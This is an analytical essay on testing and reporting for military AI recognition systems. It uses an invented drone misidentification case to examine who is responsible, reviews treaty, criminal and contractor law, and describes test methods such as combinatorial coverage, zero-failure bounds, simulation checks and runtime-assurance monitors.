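DOT&E used to publish a yearly report on the performance of major weapons. By 31 July 2026 all of its unclassified annual reports were gone from its website, according to the lawmakers who made the removal public in their letter of 12 August. They called the removal an apparent attempt to avoid disclosing information the public needs, and wrote that they did not know the department's justification, if it had one. The trend predates Hegseth, as the letter cites a December 2021 article on the office's plans to restrict information about weapons programmes.

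Operational security justifies keeping some results classified, as the lawmakers accept. An enemy could exploit a published weakness, such as Maven's in snow, and details that are harmless alone can together reveal a weakness. But security is a poor defence for removing old reports that officials had already cleared for release. Foreign intelligence services have had years to copy them, so the removal mostly affects journalists, researchers and voters.

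The lawmakers cite a law under which the director must also give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report whenever the report is classified or otherwise restricted. The passage they quote does not require the office to post that version online, so the Pentagon could argue that an empty web page does not violate it. The lawmakers say that for over 40 years Congress has intended the reports to be public.

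Information can be kept from the public and still be given to Congress, because the law already provides for classified reports that members of the armed services committees can read. These committees decide whether to pay for a weapon, and they can do little about a fault they have not heard of. Operational security cannot explain the missed report on the reorganisation in the same way, since describing how staff cuts affect an office's work reveals little about how to defeat a missile.

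Users have the strongest claim to the results, because they have to work within the system's limits. Instruction 5000.98 says that cleared people with a need to know should get prompt access to test data, including classified data. In practice, sharing the results can be difficult. Some units include allied soldiers without the right clearance, and a few programmes are so secret that even their operators are told only part of what is known. The enemy can also capture a soldier's manual. Commanders can deal with much of this by passing on the limit without the measurement behind it. For example, the warning "Do not rely on automatic recognition in snow" gives soldiers what they need and reveals less than a table of accuracy by snow depth.

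Moving results into classified channels also helps only if people can work on them there. Action officers told GAO that cuts to DOT&E's secure workspace had made it harder to oversee programmes that involve classified information. If the Pentagon wants to make fewer results public, it needs more secure workspace and more cleared staff to read the reports.

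## Who is responsible when a system fails in an unreported condition

People may die if a warning about snow never reaches a unit. Suppose an army buys a drone that circles over an area, uses a recognition model to find armoured personnel carriers, and attacks them. Its evaluators report that the model was right 93 percent of the time in "representative field conditions". During a January snowfall, a commander sends a drone over a valley road where intelligence has placed an enemy column. The drone mistakes a snow-covered minibus for a carrier and dives at it. The operator, who has a video picture and about eight seconds to call off the attack, trusts the model's label and lets it continue, and four civilians die.

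This invented incident could have come about in three ways. In the first, nobody tested the model in snow because the programme manager cancelled the winter trials to keep to the schedule, and the evaluator's report did not mention this. In the second, 60 of the 1,000 test images showed snow. The model was right on 18 of those and on 912 of the other 940, but the evaluator reported only the total of 930 correct. In the third, the evaluator also reported the 30 percent accuracy in snow and the fielding authority read it, but the training manual gave only the overall figure of 93 percent.

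### Six people and what each could have done

| Person | Nobody tested in snow | Snow result averaged away | Snow result not passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knew the training images had no snow | Knew the training images had little snow | The same, but the army had its own result |
| Evaluator | Knew of the missing trials and left them out | Had the 30 percent figure and reported only the average | Reported the figure |
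| Programme manager | Cancelled the trials | Could have asked for separate figures | Could have checked the manual |
| Fielding authority | Could have asked about winter | Could have asked what the average contained | Knew the figure and set no restriction |
| Commander | Saw the snow, had only the 93 percent | Saw the snow, had only the 93 percent | Saw the snow, had only the 93 percent |
| Operator | Had eight seconds and only the 93 percent | Had eight seconds and only the 93 percent | Had eight seconds and only the 93 percent |

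In all three histories, neither the commander nor the operator can tell an untested condition from a badly reported one, so an investigation that looks only at their decisions will miss what went wrong.

The developer knows the training data better than anyone but does not decide where the army will fly. Snow images may have been hard to get. Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, write that data sets covering the subtleties of specific operating environments mostly do not exist. They want developers to record possible points of failure and research gaps in language that non-technical readers understand. A developer that had delivered such a record would have a good defence in all three histories.

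The evaluator controls the wording of the report but often not the test range or the schedule. In the first history, the evaluator is therefore less at fault than the programme manager, but still at fault, because he or she could easily have mentioned the cancelled trials. In the second history, the evaluator is the main person at fault. In the third, most of the responsibility lies with the fielding authority, who had the figure and the power to forbid use in snow, and with whoever left the figure out of the manual.

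The commander controlled the launch and could see the weather. He could sensibly have asked headquarters about snow or sent a reconnaissance drone first. How much we can expect of him depends on how much time he had and what he could infer from the manual. Reading that the system performed well in "representative field conditions" gave him a reason not to ask. If the army had bought the system for a desert campaign and he had taken it north on his own initiative, he would carry much more of the responsibility, because the evaluators would have had no reason to expect snow.

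### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think this search for a culprit can fail in principle. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. A programmer who writes every rule meets that condition. But a learning machine's rules come from training and may keep changing in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face cases in which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

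*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow holds that fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. Also, the more autonomous a machine is, the less its choices reflect its programming. The commander did not choose the target, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame a commander for choices that were the machine's own. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Since none of the three can be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

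Sparrow had in mind future machines that act for reasons of their own. A recogniser that mistakes a minibus for a carrier is much simpler, so his argument about the commander applies only weakly, but his point about the programmers applies directly. He argues that a warning moves responsibility from the people who build a weapon to the people who use it. The commander in the minibus case received no warning, so by Sparrow's reasoning the responsibility stays with those who withheld the information.

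### Replies from command and institutions

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders can control whether a weapon does harm without steering it, and so rejects the premise that they lack control. A commander has this control if the harm follows when they give the order to deploy and does not follow otherwise. Superiors answer for human subordinates on much the same basis, although they do not control each soldier's movements.

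This reply works well against Matthias and Sparrow, but an incomplete report weakens it. Responsibility normally requires knowledge as well as control, and the commander in the valley had control but did not know that the drone was untested in snow. Ignorance excuses people only if it is not their own fault. He has a fairly good excuse because the manual omitted this fact, but he would have had none if the manual had included it.

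Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armed forces already spread responsibility across a chain of command, and that developers and political leaders who set the conditions for a weapon's use deserve a share. This view fits the minibus case better than looking for one culprit, but it raises what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, each can blame the others, and nobody's share seems large enough to justify punishment.

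Dividing the work also weakens the checks. If six people each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing that the report did not cover snow, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But if each assumes that someone else has looked, the six checks may amount to one or none.

### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it was closed, but it had stuck open. They received much of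 the blame even though the light did not measure whether the valve was closed.

Like that light, the 93 percent in the manual accurately measures one thing, but the operator takes it as a measure of another. After the minibus strike, investigators would have video of an operator who had eight seconds to act and did nothing, while the only record of the decision to cancel the winter trials might be an old email. The Army board that wanted a Patriot officer reprimanded also focused on someone close to the launch.

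Elish shows that an operator's closeness to an accident is poor evidence of control over it. Her argument does not clear every operator, though. If the picture had plainly shown a minibus, the operator should have stopped the attack regardless of the assurances in the manual.

### A true gap or a hidden person?

When a system fails in an unreported condition, someone is usually responsible. Responsibility does not require predicting the exact failure. Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted how the model would respond to that particular minibus, but anyone planning to use the drone in a northern country could have foreseen snow and known that they could not predict how the model would behave in it. In each of the three histories, at least one person either knew that the 93 percent figure did not cover the conditions in the valley or had hidden a bad result in it, and could have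 said so.

Some failures, however, come from conditions that no reasonable evaluator would have listed, such as an unusual combination of ice, low sun and a roof rack. If everyone was careful and the report admitted that such surprises were possible, no individual deserves blame for the deaths. The institution that chose to use the weapon still took the risk and can owe the families an explanation and compensation. Whether that fills the responsibility gap depends on what responsibility requires, and Sparrow wanted someone whom it would be fair to punish.

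Missing records can also mean that nobody can be held responsible in practice. If nobody wrote down who left the winter trials out of the report, the families are no better off than if no such person existed. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study by the US research organisation CNA, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) treat this as a risk that armies can manage. They drew 565 risks from hundreds of documents for and against autonomous weapons, and sorted the risks into 13 groups. One group is "continuity of legal accountability", meaning that some human is legally accountable for the system at every moment. Two others are logs, one kept during acquisition and one in operation. They phrase each risk as a question so that officials can turn it into a contract requirement or a commander's checklist. An acquisition log would show who cancelled the trials, but not that the person was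 wrong to do so.

### Weapon reviews and the data behind them

A state could intervene through legal review before anyone flies the drone. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to determine for every new weapon whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

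A reviewer asks, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target, because the protocol forbids weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. A lawyer can largely answer this for a rifle from its design, but for a recogniser the answer depends on error rates, which the evaluators supply. A reviewer who sees only the 93 percent might approve the drone without limits, while one who sees 30 percent in snow could approve it on condition that nobody uses it in snow. If nobody has tested it in snow, the reviewer can still ask for trials or impose the same condition, provided that the report discloses the omission.

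In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets the duty as covering a weapon's normal or expected use, so states need not foresee every possible misuse. Snow in a northern country is clearly part of normal use. Timing is a bigger weakness, because a reviewer may have to decide before the operational test is over. A briefing note on the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, points out that states conduct legal reviews and assurance during procurement. States also rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot check which test data the lawyers saw.

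Networks make it harder to determine what needs a review. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari examines the description that a UN expert group adopted in September. The description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery. Sari argues that under the new wording, sensors and analytical software might need review simply because they could feed data to an autonomous weapon. The combination may also change from one attack to the next, so a lawyer who reviewed a drone with its own camera might have no test data for the same drone guided by another unit's radar.

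### Why a war crimes charge would probably fail

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Generally, the accused must mean to cause a result or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted this awareness as requiring near certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough. The commander thought that the drone was attacking a troop carrier, and the statute excuses a mistake of fact if it removes the required intent or knowledge.

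The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in the Galić case of 2003, holding that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes recklessness, though not simple negligence. Recklessness still means knowing about a risk and going ahead. The fielding authority in the third history comes closest to recklessness, having read the 30 percent figure and approved the drone without restriction. But it did not launch the attack, and the commander who did had not seen the figure. Criminal law usually requires the same person to have the knowledge and commit the act, but an incomplete report separates the two.

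Repeated use might change this. Suppose the snow results imply an attack on a civilian vehicle in one of every ten flights. Over twenty flights, the chance of at least one such attack is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Someone who knows the rate and orders all twenty flights is close to certain that civilians will be hit, but not certain about any one flight. It is unclear whether a court would judge the flights separately or together. A report with separate figures for each condition would at least give prosecutors the rate.

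The other grounds for criminal liability are narrow. Commanders can be guilty of failing to stop crimes they should have known about, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, and the operator had no criminal intent. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a war crime is normally liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and a careless evaluator has no such purpose.

In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people administratively, which is how such events usually end. General Joseph Votel said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

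National law can cover lesser faults, such as neglect of duty. U.S. federal law also makes it a crime to conceal a material fact from the government by a trick or scheme, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) that concealment requires a legal duty to disclose. As long as no test rule clearly requires a list of untested conditions, an evaluator who omits such a list probably has not concealed anything in the legal sense.

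### What the state owes

It is harder for a state to avoid responsibility on the grounds that each of its offices knew only part of the facts. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of any state organ counts as the conduct of the state, and the test office, the ministry and the drone unit are all organs of the same state. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is also responsible for all acts of its armed forces.

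Even if the conduct is attributable to the state, the state is responsible only if it also broke a rule. The protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The state could argue that the commander did what was feasible with the information at hand. The families could answer that the army could feasibly have given the commander a result already in its files. The families' argument seems stronger, at least in the second and third histories, but lawyers disagree about how far honest mistakes excuse a state. In the first history, the families would have to show that winter trials were a feasible precaution.

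A state may pay compensation and still admit nothing. The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The settlement did not require anyone to establish which warnings about the ship's systems had existed or who had received them.

### The contractor's duty to warn

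American courts give military suppliers a defence that depends on disclosure. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose from the death of a Marine helicopter co-pilot, David Boyle, who survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned inside. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

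1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew and the government did not.

The Court explained that it needed the third condition because a supplier would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks. The supplier might lose the contract if it disclosed them, and it would face no penalty for withholding them.

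If the drone's developer had privately tested the model in snow and seen it fail, the developer would have to tell the army or lose the defence. But the condition covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about. A developer that never tested the model in snow has nothing to disclose, so the condition discourages hiding a bad result but does not encourage anyone to look for one. In the second history, the army's own evaluators had the snow result, so the developer could argue that the government already knew about the danger.

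The first condition may be harder for AI developers to meet. The Marine Corps could examine a drawing of a hatch, but an army that orders "93 percent accuracy" and leaves the training data to the company has arguably not approved a precise design. On that view, the developer could not share the government's protection, because it made the choices that caused the failure.

*Boyle* would probably not help the families in the valley, because it concerns a defence that matters only once someone has managed to bring a suit. After the airliner shootdown, relatives sued the United States and companies that had built the *Vincennes*'s air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. Litigants have since disputed how far that protection extends to contractors, but the duty to warn is still most likely to benefit a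 military's own soldiers.

The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover triple damages from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The Supreme Court accepted in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a misleading half-truth can make a claim false. A developer might therefore be liable if its contract required tests in snow and it sought payment for a "fully tested" drone without doing them. The damages would go mainly to the treasury.

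### What the November decision in Geneva changed

None of this law was written for learned recognisers. Diplomats have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026 its parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

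The talks will start from a text that the expert group adopted on 4 September. A draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how the group approached testing and responsibility. It would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states "should" review weapons, and review them again after changes that significantly affect how they select targets. They should also use realistic tests and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's limitations in different circumstances. The draft also provides that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must have ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

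Those clauses would cover much of the minibus case. The commander and the operator would have had a claim to training that included the snow result. But the draft did not require reports to list untested conditions, and its clauses on reviews and testing used "should", so they were only recommendations. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, wanted every provision that prevents harm to become a legal requirement. It also urged the group to drop the word "significant", because a state could otherwise decide that a change, such as retraining the model on a few winter images, was too small to review.

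The adopted text differs from the December draft. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the adopted text retains measures on accountability and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards.

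For now, an army that fields the drone has the same international obligations as before the meeting. The expert group's text may still influence national policy, and a state that accepted it will find it awkward to argue that users need not understand a weapon's limits.

### What an evaluator owes

Evaluators have greater duties under professional ethics than under the law. The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, calls for full disclosure of a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties. It also calls for thorough evaluations that include possible risks, and for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. Under the code, a system whose future risks cannot be reliably predicted should be reassessed frequently or not deployed. Members should report signs of risks that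 might cause harm, and may have to go outside the normal channels if their leaders do nothing, but the code also states that careless reporting can itself do harm.

By this standard, the evaluator failed in the first two histories, even if no sentence in the report was false. In the third, the evaluator told the appropriate parties and could reasonably expect them to act, though someone who later saw the manual with its single figure would have a duty to object. The code binds only ACM members, and many military evaluators are officers, statisticians or engineers who are not members. It still fairly describes what people who rely on a report are entitled to expect.

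The ethics section (4.2.6) of the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems warns of irresponsible use that results from inadequate or misinformed evaluation or reporting. Among those involved, it lists testers who fail to "evaluate, analyze, and report the full span" of conditions in which a system does or doesn't perform adequately, programme managers who misunderstand the risks, and commanders who use a system unethically because others evaluated it badly.

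The section also poses a dilemma in which commanders urgently want an autonomous system that could save lives in a coming operation. Some expected conditions remain untested, and the system has already behaved in unintended ways several times. The guidebook asks whether anyone can ethically use it and gives no answer. Whatever the right answer, an evaluator who omits the untested conditions from the report has in effect made the decision for the commander.

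The guidebook says that responsibility for safety shifts towards designers, developers and testers. This makes sense as a description of who can still prevent an accident, since the operator with eight seconds can do less than the people who had two years. But the guidebook is not a directive and does not cover organisational roles and responsibilities, so it gives testers more responsibility without giving them any power. It also excludes software that only advises people, such as Lavender.

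Evaluators often lack what they would need to carry that responsibility. The guidebook warns that suppliers may refuse to share key data with them by calling it proprietary. A programme manager can cancel trials, and a superior can shorten a report. Since the 2025 cuts, DOT&E staff have taken on more programmes and unfamiliar fields. It would be unfair to blame an evaluator for failing to run trials that someone else cancelled, or for missing a weakness in data that the developer withheld. Blaming evaluators for every failure in an untested condition would only move Elish's crumple zone from the operator to the test office.

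These limits are a much better excuse for not testing a condition than for not reporting the gap. An evaluator without time can write that the analysis covers only the overall average. One without data can name the supplier that refused to provide them. One without authority over the schedule can record who cancelled the winter trials and, if a superior deletes the passage, object in writing or decline to sign. Declining to sign may end the evaluator's career, so an institution that expects it has to protect the people who do it. Evaluators working outside their field may not notice that a condition is missing. Under the ACM code, professionals should work only within their competence, but when an agency has no specialist left, those who decided on its staffing share the responsibility for what its reports omit.

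To meet this duty, the evaluator also has to list first the untested conditions that the unit is likely to encounter and in which a failure could kill someone. Otherwise, he could attach an unranked list of 300 untested conditions, from volcanic ash to solar storms, and shift the blame to the commander without giving him useful knowledge about likely conditions such as snow.

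## Test and reporting methods that narrow the gap

Programme managers can object that every report will have gaps because nobody can test a system in every condition. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, it estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, enemies and friendly forces could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways.

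An evaluator who tests only 9 of 81 operating conditions can still report the limits of the testing fully by naming the other 72. The practical problem is choosing the nine well and estimating how much could still go wrong in the rest.

### Deriving the conditions from the mission

The Department of Defense advises testers to start from the mission and ask what the system must do, where, when, how and with whom. It also suggests drawing the main tasks as storyboards and having operators check them. The invented drone that mistook a snow-covered minibus for an armoured carrier, for example, might have the mission of attacking carriers on roads in a northern country from October to April. Testers who asked where and when it must operate would list snow, fog, low sun and long nights. Asking "with whom" would add friendly carriers, buses and ambulances. They would also list the enemy's netting,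 smoke and jamming.

Testers then divide each factor into levels. "Snow" might be too coarse, because a dusting on the road and a blizzard affect a camera very differently. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), Hans-Werner Wiesbrock, who works on tests for automatic trains, recommends dividing conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within one class. He admits that testers can hardly ever achieve this systematically, but thinks a rough division is much better than none.

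Expert intuition about which factors matter can be wrong. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025), which DOT&E supported, describes a way to check it. Researchers leave one combination of conditions out of the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare its results on images with and without that combination. For a set of satellite images of aircraft, resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both false alarms and missed aircraft. Season affected only missed aircraft, and maximum camera angle affected neither. Someone familiar with the Air Force's missile-recognition test might have expected angle to matter most. The method requires training a new model for every combination left out, and the results may not apply to other models.

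Listing the operating conditions is useful even before test flights begin. If the list includes snow and the programme manager cancels the winter trials, the empty row for snow shows readers that the trials are missing.

### Nine flights instead of 81

Suppose the list for the drone comes down to four factors with three levels each. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Combinatorial testing picks a small set of runs that still contains every pair of levels. Nine are enough here:

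| Flight | Weather | Light | View | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Low | None |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Oblique | Weak |
| 3 | Clear | Night | Overhead | Strong |
| 4 | Fog | Day | Oblique | Strong |
| 5 | Fog | Dusk | Overhead | None |
| 6 | Fog | Night | Low | Weak |
| 7 | Snow | Day | Overhead | Weak |
| 8 | Snow | Dusk | Low | Strong |
| 9 | Snow | Night | Oblique | None |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops tools for this kind of testing. NIST gives a formula for the number of combinations of t factors, when there are n factors with v levels each:

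vᵗ × n! / (t! (n − t)!)

For pairs (t = 2), the total is 9 × 6 = 54. Each of the nine flights covers six pairs, and no two flights share a pair, so together they cover all 54.

A tester who starts from a clear day and changes one factor at a time also needs nine flights but covers only 30 of the 54 pairs. That plan never tests fog together with strong jamming, a combination that matters for a drone that navigates by camera when it loses GPS.

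Each flight contains four of the 108 three-way combinations, so the nine flights cover 36, or only a third. A drone that fails only when it looks straight down on snow at dusk would pass every flight. The plan includes snow at dusk, snow from overhead and dusk from overhead, but never all three together.

How many conditions a test should combine depends on how many it takes to cause a failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST has seen none that needed more than six, so for strong assurance it recommends testing combinations of four to six factors, not just pairs. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal self-driving car crash that required a white truck, a bright sky, and a particular truck height and angle. It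 also summarises a 2023 comparison of test methods for automated driving, in which testing three-way combinations found every type of fault, while random and search-based testing did not do so in all experiments.

The early NIST studies concerned conventional software. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve only a few factors. An experiment in *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) shows how far testing pairs of factors can fall short with learned models. Wan and Wang asked four models 1,500 questions about photographs. They degraded the photographs, for instance with blur, and added small errors to the wording that left the meaning intact. One model correctly answered "black" with slight blur alone and with misspellings alone, but answered "brown" with both.

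Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, got 26 to 29 percent of the questions they had answered correctly under each change alone wrong under at least one of 400 combinations of changes. They failed less than 0.6 percent of the individual combined tests, so an average score would have hidden the problem. Of the questions they also answered correctly under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, they got 11 to 14 percent wrong under at least one milder combination.

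Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests. Sets that covered every pair found 53 to 57 percent of the vulnerable questions, the harshest combinations found 65 to 68 percent, and combinations that had made other models fail found about 80 percent. The models were small and the photographs civilian, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a military recogniser would perform. They do suggest that testers should treat pairs as a minimum and add combinations from earlier failures, including those of other systems.

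Testers can also count the combinations of conditions in data they already have. An older NIST report recommends measuring which combinations existing tests cover and adding tests for the rest. Counting the combinations in a model's training data gives a rough forecast of where the model will perform poorly. Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained on images of aircraft in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while a model trained on northern images did no worse on southern ones. The northern images covered more of the pairs of conditions found in the southern images than vice versa. Adding a few northern images chosen to fill such gaps can therefore help more than adding many at random. In a related experiment, adding images chosen this way produced better results than adding the same number of random ones.

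### What a run without failures proves

Nine flights can reveal a fault, but they are too few to show how often the drone fails. Suppose testers make n independent trials and see no failures. If p is the chance of failure in one trial, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which so lucky a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

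The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. After 100 flawless trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 3,000, the upper limit is 0.1 percent, but a single failure among them would raise it to about 0.16 percent.

The limit holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. If 150 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, the limit for snow is 3/150, or 2 percent, which is twenty times the overall limit. If none did, the trials put no limit on the failure rate in snow.

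A set of tests designed to cover combinations of conditions is therefore a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. A third of the nine flights take place in snow, regardless of how long snow covers the country each year, so their overall score would not weight conditions by how often they occur.

Wiesbrock therefore argues that test cases must represent the setting in which people will use the system, or that testers must weight the results to match it. He is right about estimating a failure rate, but a sample that mirrors the field contains few rare conditions, such as snow at dusk, so it is slow to reveal faults that appear only in them. Testers need one set of cases chosen to expose faults and another drawn to represent the mission, and they should report the results separately.

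### Simulation, and how to check it

According to a Department of Defense guidebook, simulation that runs faster than real time can test an autonomous system in trillions of scenarios, far more than pilots could fly. The guidebook recommends using these large, cheap batches of simulations to find the conditions that would teach testers the most, then flying those for real. Testing can also move to real hardware in steps. In the guidebook's example, engineers first run the flight software with a simulated aircraft, then on a small drone, the RQ-23A TigerShark, and then on the X-62A VISTA, which stands in for a fighter, before installing it in the aircraft it is meant for.

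The simulation is useful as evidence only if it behaves like the real system. Testers check this by repeating some simulated trials in the field and comparing the results. The guidebook calls for comparing the spread as well as the average. Suppose a simulation puts the drone an average of 20 metres from its target in a crosswind, with nearly every flight within 30 metres. Real flights also average 20 metres, but one in 15 misses by more than 100 metres. The simulation matches the average but does not reproduce the large misses, which could kill someone. Testers would have to find the flaw, correct it and rerun the large batch of simulated trials.

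A simulation that matches real tests in rain may still be wrong about snow. If nobody has compared the simulated snow with real snow, the report should label the snow results "simulation only". The 3/n rule can also mislead here, because a million simulated flights without a failure put an upper limit of three in a million on the failure rate only in the simulation. The guidebook warns against relying too heavily on simulation and recommends that the government own the simulation, so that it is independent of the developer's goals.

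### Looking for failures on purpose

In adversarial testing, people or software play the enemy. The Department of Defense recommends that they attack the system repeatedly, changing their methods as they learn how it responds. For the drone, a team might spend a week trying to disguise a carrier as a lorry with white sheets and plywood. It should also look for everyday loads, such as a roof rack full of pipes, that make a minibus look like a carrier. Civilians would suffer from this second weakness, and an enemy has little reason to point it out.

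Boundary testing looks for the point at which performance changes sharply. Suppose the drone recognises 95 percent of vehicles when visibility is 2,000 metres and 55 percent when it is 1,000. Testers next try 1,500 metres and get 94 percent, then 1,250 metres and get 91 percent. After these two extra rounds, they know the sharp drop lies between 1,000 and 1,250 metres, and they can give commanders a rule against using the drone when visibility is below 1,250 metres. The guidebook lists software that automates such searches for unmanned vehicles. The method works best when there is only one drop, but learned software may also fail in a small range of conditions that the search skips.

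Both methods are designed to find failures, so the failure rate in these tests will be far higher than in ordinary use, and evaluators should report it separately.

Hazard analysis, which experts can do on paper, provides the best evidence in the guidebook that deliberate searching finds faults early. Experts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each command could cause harm. A command might be missing, wrong, or badly timed, or it might last too long or too briefly. A team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had passed its required safety reviews but before its test flights. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that the reviews had missed, and these findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The case has no comparison group, and nobody can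 know how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident.

### Software that notices unfamiliar conditions

Some untested conditions will still occur in use. Runtime assurance addresses them with a separate program that monitors the system during a mission and restricts it when it approaches a limit. A Department of Defense guidebook describes this program as a deterministic wrapper, which follows fixed rules even when the software inside it has learned its behaviour. The wrapper can override that software and put the system into a safe state. The guidebook explains that the monitor recovers the aircraft when something goes wrong in a test flight, so testers can try riskier manoeuvres, then restart and continue.

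For the recognition drone, the monitor would compare present conditions with the range of conditions tested. It could use the temperature, the forecast, the camera angle and the brightness of the image. It should not depend on the recogniser's confidence, which gave no warning in the Air Force test. Lanus and Freeman propose using the combinations of conditions already covered to detect when a system is entering unfamiliar ones. If the records include snow by day and clear weather at dusk but never snow at dusk, the monitor can flag that combination even though snow and dusk each appear in the records.

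The restriction has to suit the machine. The drone could keep searching but lose the ability to attack. A boat that stops may create a new danger, as the collision off California showed.

A monitor makes mistakes too. If it recognises 95 percent of snowy scenes, ten of every 200 flights in snow will go unrestricted. Engineers can set it to restrict flights more readily, but then it will block more flights in good conditions. It also cannot react to a factor that nobody thought to measure. The Department of Defense acknowledges that defining the safe boundary across many conditions is a significant challenge and that the monitor itself needs testing. The hazard analysis of the uncrewed aircraft shows why, because the problems it found included inadequate protection of the aircraft's flight limits and a possibly unsafe handover from the software to a human.

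The guidebook would allow weaker evidence about the autonomous software once a validated monitor is on board. That is reasonable if the monitor has passed tests in the conditions where the software is weak. If snow causes both to fail, the monitor gives no protection in the conditions where it is most needed.

### A report page for the drone

None of this helps a commander who receives only the figure "93 percent". Suppose the evaluator in the minibus case breaks down the results for the 1,000 test images by condition. The figures below are invented.

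| Condition | Images | Correct (95% interval) | Civilian vehicles labelled as carriers | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 600 | 98.5% (97–99%) | 1 of 250 | Attack; operator can call it off |
| Clear, dusk | 150 | 96% (92–98%) | 1 of 60 | Attack only after operator confirms target |
| Rain, day | 120 | 93% (87–97%) | 2 of 50 | Attack only after operator confirms target |
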